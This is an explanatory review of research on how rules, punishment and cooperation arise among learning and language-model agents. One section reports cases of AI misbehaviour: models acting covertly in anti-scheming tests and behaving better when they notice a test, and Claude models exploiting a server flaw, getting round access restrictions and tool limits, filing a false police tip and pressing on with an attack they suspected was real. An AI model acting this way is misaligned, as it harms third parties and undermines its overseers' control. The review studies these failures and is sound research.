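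An agent can also be built to penalise itself, through something like guilt. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Luís Moniz Pereira and colleagues (2017) had agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma while counting their own defections. When the count reached a threshold, a guilt-prone agent reduced its own payoff. If agents did this regardless of whom they were playing, guilt died out, because agents without it did better. Cooperation could last only when agents also considered whether their partners made amends. An agent that punishes itself is therefore at the same disadvantage as one that gives up payoff to punish others, and it needs some protection from agents that don't punish themselves.

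A similar penalty can be used to train a language model. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi (2025) had a small model play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and subtracted reward whenever it defected against an opponent that had just cooperated. The model learned not to do this, and the habit carried over to some other simple games. The penalty applied only during training. Afterwards, the model kept the norm because training had changed its tendencies, even though defecting no longer reduced its reward.

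### Programs that read one another

Gauthier's trustworthy agent does better than a pretender only if others can tell them apart. With people this requires some insight into character, but with a program others can read the code. Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the consequences in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where each player writes a program that receives the text of the other player's program before choosing an action. The players cannot change their programs afterwards.

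In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, suppose A submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. If B submits the same program, both get 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though they play only once. Tennenholtz proved that this method can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, so it leaves as many equilibria to choose from as the folk theorem does.

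If programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, two that behave in the same way will defect against each other when one contains an extra space. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Mihály Bárász and colleagues, 2014) instead describes a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will find the proofs and cooperate, although this seems circular because each proof depends on the other program's proof.

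Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) gives a simpler method. With a small probability *ε*, the program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs play each other, each simulation starts another until one cooperates immediately, after 1/*ε* runs on average. Each earlier run then copies that move, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects against this one gets 3 with probability *ε* and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2*ε*. Mutual cooperation gives each program 2, so defecting earns less as long as *ε* is below 1/2.

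In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs that could read their opponents' code, and the models revised their programs over repeated games. Some programs cooperated, while others tried to deceive or exploit the opponent.

A model can commit itself to what a short program does by writing that program, but the model is much harder to inspect than the program. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from them how it will act in every situation. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, suggest that agents could check one another's source code for a cooperative disposition before they interact. If the disposition comes from a written instruction, another agent could confirm that the instruction is there, but would still need evidence that the model obeys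 it.

### Do trained-in rules bind language models?

Developers now train models on written principles as well as on examples of good answers. In OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, a model first writes answers that reason about the relevant parts of a written policy. The developers then remove the policy from the instructions and train the model to reason the same way without it. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with another model that can read the policy grading the answers.

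In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research used this method to teach models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking an instruction or withholding information. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they reported that across 26 tests that differed from the training, OpenAI's o3 acted covertly in 13% of cases before the training and 0.4% afterwards. However, the trained models recognised more often that they were in a test, and further experiments showed that this recognition made covert actions rarer. The improvement in ordinary use may therefore be smaller.

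In model spec midtraining, developers train a model on a large collection of documents that discuss the principles before it learns from examples of how to answer. They hope it will then apply the principles in situations the examples don't cover. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with an invented shipping business, where the model had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. It could pick the cheapest ship or follow a charter of seven rules, which cost about 50% more on average.

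Baines and colleagues trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest ship was also the one the charter required. When the charter later required a more expensive ship, the model followed it 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that put profit first, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

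The 2% of examples also made the model follow the charter less often as doing so required giving up more. Without them, it followed the charter at about the same rate even as the sacrifice grew, much like an agent that ranks the rule above every other consideration. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking a model about its principles is a poor way to find out whether it will follow them.

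The model was even less reliable at following rules it had only read about. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the seven rules. The model learned these fully but followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. Reinforcement learning sometimes led a version that reasoned before answering to quote the charter word for word and then choose the cheapest ship anyway.

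Baines and colleagues caution that AI companies may use different methods from the ones they tested. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* also reports disappointing results. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in closely related tests, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

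Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written constitution, yet its report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the models acted improperly on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and the model sent in a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

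Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and less serious than in earlier incidents where Claude attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. When Anthropic assessed those incidents, it edited a transcript to include stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was more likely but continued the attack. However, the models never strayed from their assigned exercises or hid what they had done, and in some cases they tried to stop.

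These models seem to have been too committed to the task. Under Cohen and Levesque's reason-based version of commitment, an agent that attacks a system because it believes the system is simulated should stop once it doubts this. Claude behaved more like a single-minded agent, which continues as long as success looks possible. A developer who trains a model to finish difficult tasks may therefore be strengthening its commitment to the task while weakening the rules that should limit that commitment.

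The cases cannot show how often trained-in rules fail, because Anthropic did not say how many incidents it found or how many transcripts it reviewed (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). Its response, however, relied on prevention. Anthropic switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that blocks an attempt to escape a test before the action runs.

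People who set out to make a model break its rules often succeed. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, cite a study in which attacks got past 12 recent defences against malicious instructions, most of them more than 90% of the time. They conclude that controls on what a model is disposed to do are useful but give no guarantee. They designed the external system they recommend instead, but the evidence on midtraining supports their conclusion, since training can make violations much rarer but not impossible.

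### Gaps that a contract leaves

An unreliable disposition can still be worth having, because external rules also have limits. Huang and colleagues give the example of two firms whose agents develop software together. A contract can penalise an agent that contributes nothing, but it cannot penalise low effort if nobody can measure effort. So even if the contract rules out the worst behaviour, the agents can still be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 2 if both work hard and 1 if neither does, but if only one works hard, it gets 0 and the other gets 3.

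Huang and colleagues prove that some welfare is always lost when a contract must treat different situations alike and self-interested agents would never settle on the best outcome in some of those situations. Much of this conclusion is already assumed, as they partly acknowledge. The loss need not occur if the contract can cover every relevant situation or make unlimited payments for the right result. The proof is most useful for identifying where to expect a loss.

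A prosocial agent can have reason to work hard even when nobody observes its effort. In one model, such an agent maximises its own payoff plus *λ* times everyone's total payoff. In the software example, working hard alongside a hard worker is worth 2 + 4*λ* and slacking is worth 3 + 3*λ*. Once *λ* reaches 1, working hard is at least as good as slacking, and the same holds if the other agent slacks.

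To test this, Huang and colleagues had five language models play a prisoner's dilemma with a hidden choice of effort. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's, and gave the rest neither instruction. The agents could also negotiate contracts, and in one condition a program enforced them. The table shows the group's average scores, with 100 as the best result.

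| | Told to be selfish | No instruction | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| **Unenforced contract** | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| **Enforced contract** | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Selfish agents under an enforced contract cooperated in 82% of cases but often put in less effort, which the contract could not control. In a separate fishing game, a program enforced the catch limits the agents had agreed on, but selfish agents still tried to exceed them in 28% of rounds.

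The researchers had told the prosocial agents to pursue the group's total, so those agents' scores are less impressive than they look. The middle column, for agents with no instruction, is more informative. Without a contract, these agents did little better than selfish ones, and Huang and colleagues estimated that four of the five models had a *λ* at or near zero. But an agreement that nobody enforced raised the agents' score to almost 89, about as high as an enforced one did. Most of the remaining gap between enforced and unenforced agreements in this game therefore appeared only when somebody had told the agents to be selfish, which the owner of a trading agent might well do.

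Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues note that a single selfish agent can cause a shared resource to collapse while earning more than the others. They made their agents prosocial by instructing them to be, so their results don't show that training could reliably produce prosociality.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had already drawn a different lesson from the theory of incomplete contracts in 2019. As Hyland-Wood and colleagues explain, the pair compare the objective that developers train into a model to a contract, because neither can cover every case. Incomplete contracts work among people because external courts and norms fill the gaps. If the comparison holds, a trained-in disposition may help in cases a contract doesn't cover, but it will have gaps too, such as the two charter rules that Baines and colleagues described to their model but never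 demonstrated.

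## Can learning agents discover enforcement by trial and error?

Courts and norms can fill the gaps in a contract only if somebody enforces them. In most of the artificial systems described so far, a designer decided who would punish and for what. Learning agents could in principle work this out themselves.

Punishment is hard to discover by trial and error. In the earlier public goods game, a contributor who paid 2 units to fine the free-rider gained 5 units in the next round, because the free-rider changed its behaviour at once. But a learning agent changes slowly. If it takes 100 fines to make the free-rider contribute, the punisher pays 200 units before it gains anything, and it will probably have learned to stop punishing long before then. Even if it persists, contributors who paid nothing for fines gain just as much, and the punisher cannot easily tell that its fines caused the improvement.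 Working out which earlier action led to a later reward is called the credit assignment problem.

Agents also have to learn punishment and compliance together. Free-riders have no reason to change until others punish them reliably, which others have no reason to do until free-riders respond. At the start of training, agents act mostly at random, so they punish contributors about as often as free-riders.

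These difficulties persist in recent work. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave agents trained with several established learning methods an action for punishing others. In most of the games, most of these agents never learned to use it effectively.

### The poisonous berry

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) made the problem easier by rewarding agents for punishing others. Eight agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, collecting berries of 24 colours. They see only the coloured pixels around them and start with no knowledge of berries or punishment. Each berry is worth 4 points, and there are enough for everyone. But pink berries are poisonous. An agent that eats one gets only 1 point per berry, starting 100 steps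 later.

An agent can also fire a beam at a neighbour, in which case the agent loses 20 points and the neighbour loses 35. Some berries may be taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour, which the other agents can see but it cannot. Whoever hits a marked agent receives an extra 35 points, and so gains 15 instead of losing 20. An agent that fired without looking for the mark would gain points on average only if more than four in seven of its targets were marked.

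Köster and colleagues compared a condition with no taboo, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous pink berries. By the time the poison took effect, an agent had eaten many other berries that could have been the cause. The learning algorithm also processed experience in stretches of 100 steps, so a pink berry and its effect rarely fell in the same stretch. Even without a taboo, agents with a different algorithm might have done better.

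With a taboo, the agents first learned to stop firing at unmarked neighbours. They then got better at hitting marked ones, and punishments became more frequent. They began to eat fewer taboo berries only after that, which left fewer violators to punish. After this initial learning, groups with a taboo earned more points than groups without one, even though each successful punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points.

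Adding the pointless taboo to the useful one raised earnings further in the middle of training. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and groups with both taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth than groups with only the useful taboo. The difference in the sixth was no longer significant after a correction for making ten comparisons.

This happens because punishing is a general skill, while compliance has to be learned separately for each rule. Chasing and hitting a marked agent works the same way whichever berry that agent ate. With a second taboo, there were more violators early in training, so agents got more practice at punishing. They then punished faster and more reliably, which made it easier to learn which berries to avoid. Late in training, agents with both taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although their world contained twice as many.

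Köster and colleagues checked this by putting individual agents in an empty room with a single object. Agents trained with both taboos were quicker to punish a marked agent and more inclined to avoid the pink berry. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more often early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance.

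The main limit is that the designers chose the taboos and supplied the reward for correct punishment. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show punishment would arise without these choices. Second-order free-riding could not occur, because punishers earned more than agents that left punishment to others.

The poison also harms only the agent that eats it, so avoiding it is in that agent's own interest, and the useful taboo does not address a social dilemma. The pointless taboo is a better test of enforcement, since agents gave up a harmless berry worth 4 points only because others punished them for eating it.

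### Pointless rules as information

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) had already suggested another benefit of such rules. They call a rule "silly" if breaking it has no direct material effect on anyone else, however much the rule means to the people who follow it. Their example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, which they keep warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. Others mock the one man who makes longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers.

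Members can learn from silly rules whether their group still enforces rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100, building on Hadfield and Weingast's model of collective punishment. A fixed share of members always punish violations they witness, and the rest never do. A would-be violator obeys if the bystander is a punisher. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the would-be violator obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Members therefore benefit from staying only if more than half the group are punishers. They don't know the exact share, but they learn about it from each bystander they observe, and they can leave for good.

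Suppose 60% of members are punishers, but a crisis has made everyone less sure of that figure. In the simulation, each member then behaves as if it had seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. If it sees one bystander fail to punish, its estimate drops from 60% to 1.2/3, or 40%, and it may leave a group that is worth staying in. If it had the equivalent of 50 observations, its estimate would drop only to about 59%.

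Silly rules provide extra observations at little risk, because nobody suffers when a violation goes unpunished. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and punishers lost little by signaling their readiness to punish, about 75% of groups survived the crisis, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. If the share of punishers had really fallen to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members.

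When members already had a good idea of the share of punishers, silly rules only lowered payoffs. At a loss of 0.02 per signal, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly.

The punishers in this model never decide whether to punish, so the model explains how silly rules could help a group that already enforces its rules. In Köster and colleagues' experiment, silly rules help a group learn to enforce its rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask whether people would find it harder to judge how well their group enforces the important rules if large numbers of artificial agents, such as self-driving cars, ignored the silly ones.

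### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the agents develop their own list of offences. All the agents see a public record of every chance one agent had to punish another, and whether it did. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view. An agent earns a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts punishment, and loses twice as much for punishing when its classifier predicts no punishment. Agents lose nothing by not punishing, so there is no metanorm.

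In one of the two games, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. But half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which helps the others spot free-riders. Agents can freeze one another with a beam, and an agent that is hit again soon afterwards loses 10 points.

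Agents have selfish reasons to use the beam, such as keeping a rival away from a berry, so the classifiers have examples to learn from at the start. The bonus then amplifies whatever pattern appears by chance. If agents happen to hit those that plant green slightly more often than they hit others, the classifiers learn to predict this, the agents earn bonuses for doing it, and the difference grows.

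Over 20 runs, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and the agents earned more than ordinary learners. They also did better in a second game, where they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. They used the beam at least as often as ordinary learners in both games, so the gains came from aiming it better.

Some groups settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred another colour. Boyd and Richerson showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, and here the same effect arose through learning.

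Vinitsky and colleagues stopped updating the classifiers partway through training, because otherwise the agents' earnings rose and then fell. One possible reason is that once an offence becomes rare, the classifiers get no new examples and stop recognising it. Axelrod's metanorm also weakened once violations became rare. The public record helped too, since agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did worse than agents with the full record, though still better than ordinary learners.

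The two experiments left different parts to the agents:

| | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Which acts deserve punishment** | Built in | Learned from the group |
| **Reward for punishing them** | Built in | Built in |
| **How to catch violators** | Learned | Learned |
| **Which acts to avoid** | Learned | Learned |

Köster and colleagues point out that people may have something like Vinitsky's bonus. Henrich and Boyd suggested that a slight tendency to conform by punishing what others punish could sustain punishment if groups also penalise members who fail to punish. But a designer still has to add the bonus to artificial agents.

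### Learning what to punish, with a formula for when

Rewarding agents for punishing can backfire. In one game that Tang and colleagues used, two agents collect coins. Each coin is worth 1 point to whoever picks it up, but if it is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2 points. Under a method from a 2022 paper by Yaman and others, which also gives bonuses for punishing in line with the group, both agents punished every action and never learned to collect coins. This shows that agents may pursue the bonus at the expense of the task, but it does not refute Vinitsky and colleagues' results, which came from different games with many more agents.

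Tang and colleagues' own method has no such bonus. Each agent first learns which actions by others would most reduce its own reward. It then follows a fixed formula that has it punish more harmful actions more heavily, and punish less often if earlier punishment has not reduced them.

One test used a public goods game with five players, a multiplier of 3 and an endowment of 1. Each unit contributed returns 0.6 to its owner, so a player gains 0.4 by keeping it. If all four other players fine a free-rider, any fine above 0.1 each should make contributing worthwhile. With learning agents, a fine of 0.2 produced full cooperation only when it cost the punisher no more than 0.4, while a fine of 0.3 was enough at every cost tested. The learners thus needed a fine somewhat larger than the calculated threshold of 0.1.

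The method also led to cooperation in four more complex games. It depended on recognising harmful actions, and when Tang and colleagues replaced the component that does this with an untrained one, the total reward in the coin game fell from 24.6 to 0.01. Adjusting how often to punish made almost no difference when all the agents used the method, but it avoided wasted punishment against opponents that never changed their behaviour.

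This is progress on learning what to punish, but it does not show that self-interested agents would choose to punish when doing so leaves them worse off. The formula determines whether an agent punishes, so no agent can leave punishment to the others. Each agent also punishes whatever harms it, which is closer to retaliation than to a shared norm.

### A regulator that learns

When a central regulator punishes rule-breakers, individual agents don't have to bear the burden of doing it themselves. In 2022 Cheang, Brandão and Sichman, in *Centralized norm enforcement in mixed-motive multiagent reinforcement learning*, trained a regulator to manage a resource shared by five self-interested learners. The resource grows fastest at half its maximum size, when it produces 3,750 units a round, or 750 for each agent. But each agent can take up to 1,500, and without a regulator the agents soon used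 it all up.

The regulator sets a limit on consumption and a multiplier for the fine. An agent that exceeds the limit loses the excess times one plus the multiplier. If the limit is 750 and the multiplier is 1, an agent that takes 1,000 loses 500 and keeps 500, when it could have kept 750 by obeying. The regulator's reward is the group's total consumption. After about 500 rounds of training, each lasting up to 1,000 steps, it learned that lower limits let the resource recover. Total consumption eventually came fairly close to the maximum sustainable level.

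In a follow-up, *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, Cheang, José and Sichman found that regulators tended to do better when they could change the rule more often. But with the most frequent changes, consumption reached about 600,000 units and then dropped by a third, probably because training became unstable. Fixing the fine multiplier at 2 or 3 worked better than fixing it at 0.5 or 1, although even 0.5 makes exceeding the limit unprofitable. Cheang and colleagues suggest that larger fines give learners a clearer signal. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier didn't noticeably help.

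Here the regulator learned the content of the rule, while the program detected every violation and collected every fine. The five agents also shared one learned policy, which may have made them easier to govern than agents with different designs. Cheang and colleagues warn that a badly designed regulator could lead the group to a poor outcome.

### Telling a rule from a habit

All these agents learned through long training in one environment. An agent that joins an existing group has to work out the group's rules much faster. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents on 48 silly rules that are unlikely to appear in their training data, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Two agents that know the rule discuss difficult exam questions with a newcomer, but share their reasoning only if the newcomer's message follows the rule.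 Otherwise they reply "No response."

The newcomer answers more questions correctly with the group's help, so it has a reason to learn the rule. But it largely failed to learn it when it had only a record of the last ten debates, even when it used a leading model, Claude Sonnet. It did much better when a separate component edited its messages to fit the group's rules. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes an earlier component of this kind, which helped language-model agents learn which of a community's rule-giving institutions its members followed.

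Wynn and colleagues then gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and those that followed the real rule best tended to copy the most habits. In one case the rule required a certain symbol, but the component concluded that every message also needed a second symbol, the word "side", and the invented word "velmish".

Newcomers copied the established agents' pointless habits even when these interfered with the task. Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and gave the established agents habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. With the strongest model, the newcomer's accuracy and its compliance with the word limit both fell by more than half. Young children also copy pointless actions, but less often when copying has a downside.

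Components designed to attend to sanctions copied somewhat fewer habits. Wynn and colleagues propose that future agents ask whether the group would still have refused a message without a particular habit. An agent could test this by dropping one habit at a time and seeing whether other agents still reply.

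## Do language-model agents punish one another for breaking rules?

Wynn and colleagues instructed the established agents in their experiment to refuse to help newcomers who broke the invented rules, and the agents did so. Other researchers let the agents decide whether to punish, usually by allowing them to spend some of their own earnings to reduce another agent's.

### Agents that prefer rewards

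In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues adapted an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent picked a group, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The program multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among that group's members. Every agent then received another 20 tokens, which members of the group with sanctions could spend on one another. Each token spent either added 1 token to another member's earnings or took away 3. The agents could not talk, and the program renumbered them every round so that they could not track one another.

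If everyone contributed everything, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round. If nobody contributed, each would earn 40.

In theory, agents here could enforce contributions through punishment while spending few tokens. With all seven in one group, an agent gets back about 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it gains 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20. One punishment from each of the other six would take away 18, and they spend nothing on punishment as long as everyone contributes. To get the same result with rewards, the others would have to send each contributor about 16 tokens every round, and any of them could do better by collecting rewards and sending none.

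People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, but every model did the opposite. The last five rows of the table show reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | 1.66 | – |
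| **Llama-3.3-70B** | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| **o3-mini (high)** | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| **o3-mini (medium)** | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| **o3-mini (low)** | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

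Llama contributed slightly more than people did, although it sent about 17 rewards for every punishment. The threat of punishment does not seem to have kept its contributions high, because Llama still contributed 18.8 tokens in a single run where each punishment took away only 1 token instead of 3.

Models that punished more relative to how much they rewarded tended to earn less. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment must account for the shortfall, because contributions always raise the total and rewards leave it unchanged. But groups with more free-riders also have more reason to punish, so free-riding may explain part of the overall pattern, and the o3-mini result comes from only one run.

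The agents also had to explain their decisions, and GPT-4o sorted the explanations into 15 kinds. The four models without reasoning training cited cooperation in 92% of their explanations for contributions, compared with 28% for o1-mini. o1-mini cited free-riding in another 28%, which the other four almost never did. In one case, after choosing the group without sanctions, it wrote that nothing there encouraged cooperation, so it would do best to contribute nothing. When the other four models explained their rewards and punishments, they gave moral reasons 35% of the time and mentioned avoiding punishment or retaliation 31% of the time. Such explanations are weak evidence of what caused a decision, since a model can write a plausible reason for almost any choice.

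### Punishment that lowers contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a more common version of the game. The same four agents played together for ten rounds, and every member received 0.4 tokens for each token contributed. In one condition, agents could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Teo tested six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

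The option to punish lowered final-round contributions at all six model sizes, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. At three sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. The largest model instead punished low contributors somewhat more.

Teo found almost no retaliation among the agents, whereas human free-riders may punish cooperators out of revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. At two sizes, agents already punished high contributors in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge.

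Teo's main theory of how models choose their contributions draws on level-k theory, in which a level-0 player chooses without considering the others, a level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that training ties a level to each type of game, and that the model sticks to it instead of working out what to do as the game goes on. Without punishment, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the agents' mostly stayed flat or rose. Telling agents that they were in the final round made almost no difference. Teo reports the results on punishment separately, but they fit this theory, because an agent that doesn't adjust to what happens in the game can be neither deterred nor provoked.

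Teo reports that punishment raised people's contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2, citing Fehr and Gächter and the 16-city study by Herrmann and colleagues. But average contributions with punishment were under 6 tokens in Athens, so punishment can hardly have added 12 there. The agents also had less room to improve than people did, because without punishment they ended at 8 to 16 tokens. This could explain a smaller gain from punishment, but not why punishment lowered their contributions. Teo also warns that the pattern of who received punishment was unstable, and that the program counted unreadable replies as decisions not to punish.

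*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found much the same with models from several families. Adding punishment lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, in one case by about half the endowment. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and did not change in the two models that never punished.

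Punishment also did badly in a simulated market. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3 trade goods for 200 rounds and gradually added programs that always cheated. They instructed the DeepSeek agents to care only about their own earnings. When these agents could pay 1 unit to take 3 from another agent, they earned an average of 685 units over the run, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk.

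Ng and Shen blame second-order free-riding, in which each agent leaves punishment to the others. But if that were all that happened, the agents should have earned about as much as agents that could only talk, and they earned less. This suggests that they did pay to punish, or that the option to punish disrupted their trade in some other way. The difference could also be due to chance, because each condition had only one run.

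### Punishment in an evolving population

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied populations whose strategies change over generations. Twelve copies of a model play a donor game in which one agent decides how much of its resources to give another, which receives twice that amount. No pair meets twice, but a donor sees what share the recipient gave to its last partner, what that partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

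In a second version, donors could also punish a recipient by spending some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer on average than in the first version, those of GPT-4o changed little, and those of Gemini 1.5 Flash became much poorer. Gemini punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o in 1.65% and Claude in 0.06%.

Gemini's losses are easy to understand, since every unit spent on punishment destroys two more. Claude's gain is harder to explain, because it punished only about four times in roughly 7,200 encounters across five runs. The prompt warned agents that others might punish them, which may have deterred them from giving too little. The gain could also be luck. Without punishment, Claude's populations learned to cooperate in three runs and failed in two. The successful populations started with average donations of 50%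 to 54%, and the other two with 44% and 47%, so a few more generous strategies at the start might have been enough to produce the gain.

Claude's agents could also sanction one another by donating less, which didn't use up any of their own resources. One strategy from the tenth generation reduced the donation whenever the recipient had just given less than 24%. Cooperation was weaker when donors could see only one step back. Donors who could see further back may have used the extra information to judge whether a recipient had good reason to give little, or simply to learn how generous the population was.

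### Punishing the punishers

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts Axelrod's norms game for seven agents based on GPT-4. Each agent takes a test worth about 50 points or cheats to get about 30 more. The program then reveals who cheated, and the agents discuss the results in turn. A speaker can give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. The payoffs are Axelrod's multiplied by ten. The prompt also tells each agent how bold and vengeful to be, for instance "5 out of 7".

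Agents punished most when both scores were high. In two of the ten runs with high scores, nearly everyone cheated, and other agents punished those that punished cheating because they judged that punishing disrupted order when everybody cheated. In two other runs, a cheat retaliated against an honest agent for punishing another cheat, and in two more nobody punished anyone.

These agents punished others for punishing violations. Horiguchi and colleagues call this hostility a metanorm, but under Axelrod's metanorm, agents punish those who let violations pass. The result is closer to the outcome Boyd and Richerson warned of, in which punishment protects cheating.

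If an agent is told to be vengeful, its behavior is weak evidence of how readily the model would punish without that instruction. Warnakulasuriya et al. also assigned strategies to their agents, but in some runs they let the model decide how severely to punish. In those runs, defectors took over by the second round of selection, so the punishments the model chose were apparently too weak.

When agents write their own rules, they seem to avoid peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules to adopt in 30 runs across three environments. They proposed many penalties, all for an overseer or the software to impose, and never proposed that members pay to punish one another.

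Language models sometimes punish others even when they are only bystanders. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes a game in which a bystander watches one player divide 30 points with another and can spend up to 9 points to punish the divider. It concludes that language models put emotion ahead of cost when they enforce fairness. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), simulated people punished on behalf of others 16 percentage points less often when their decisions were private.

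### Goals that the experimenter supplies

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, object that experimenters usually give the agents their goals. Vallinder and Hughes, for instance, told agents to maximise their units and let only the richest half survive. The resulting behaviour follows largely from the payoffs and does not show what the models would treat as important without them. Outside the laboratory, a firm might tell its purchasing agent to "get a good deal" when training has also inclined the agent to help the supplier's agent. The purchasing agent would then have to weigh these two aims without a score to guide it.

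This objection matters less for agents that people deploy with a clear goal, such as profit, because the experiments resemble their situation. It is more serious for claims about how models generally tend to treat one another.

Anagnou and Salge suggest testing whether a behaviour disappears once agents can no longer reward or punish one another. Teo in effect ran this test for costly punishment, and the agents contributed slightly more without it, so the threat of punishment is not what keeps them contributing. Anagnou and Salge also recommend measuring what agents do after a sanction, since an agent may apologise and promise to change but then behave as before.

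### Famous games and identical players

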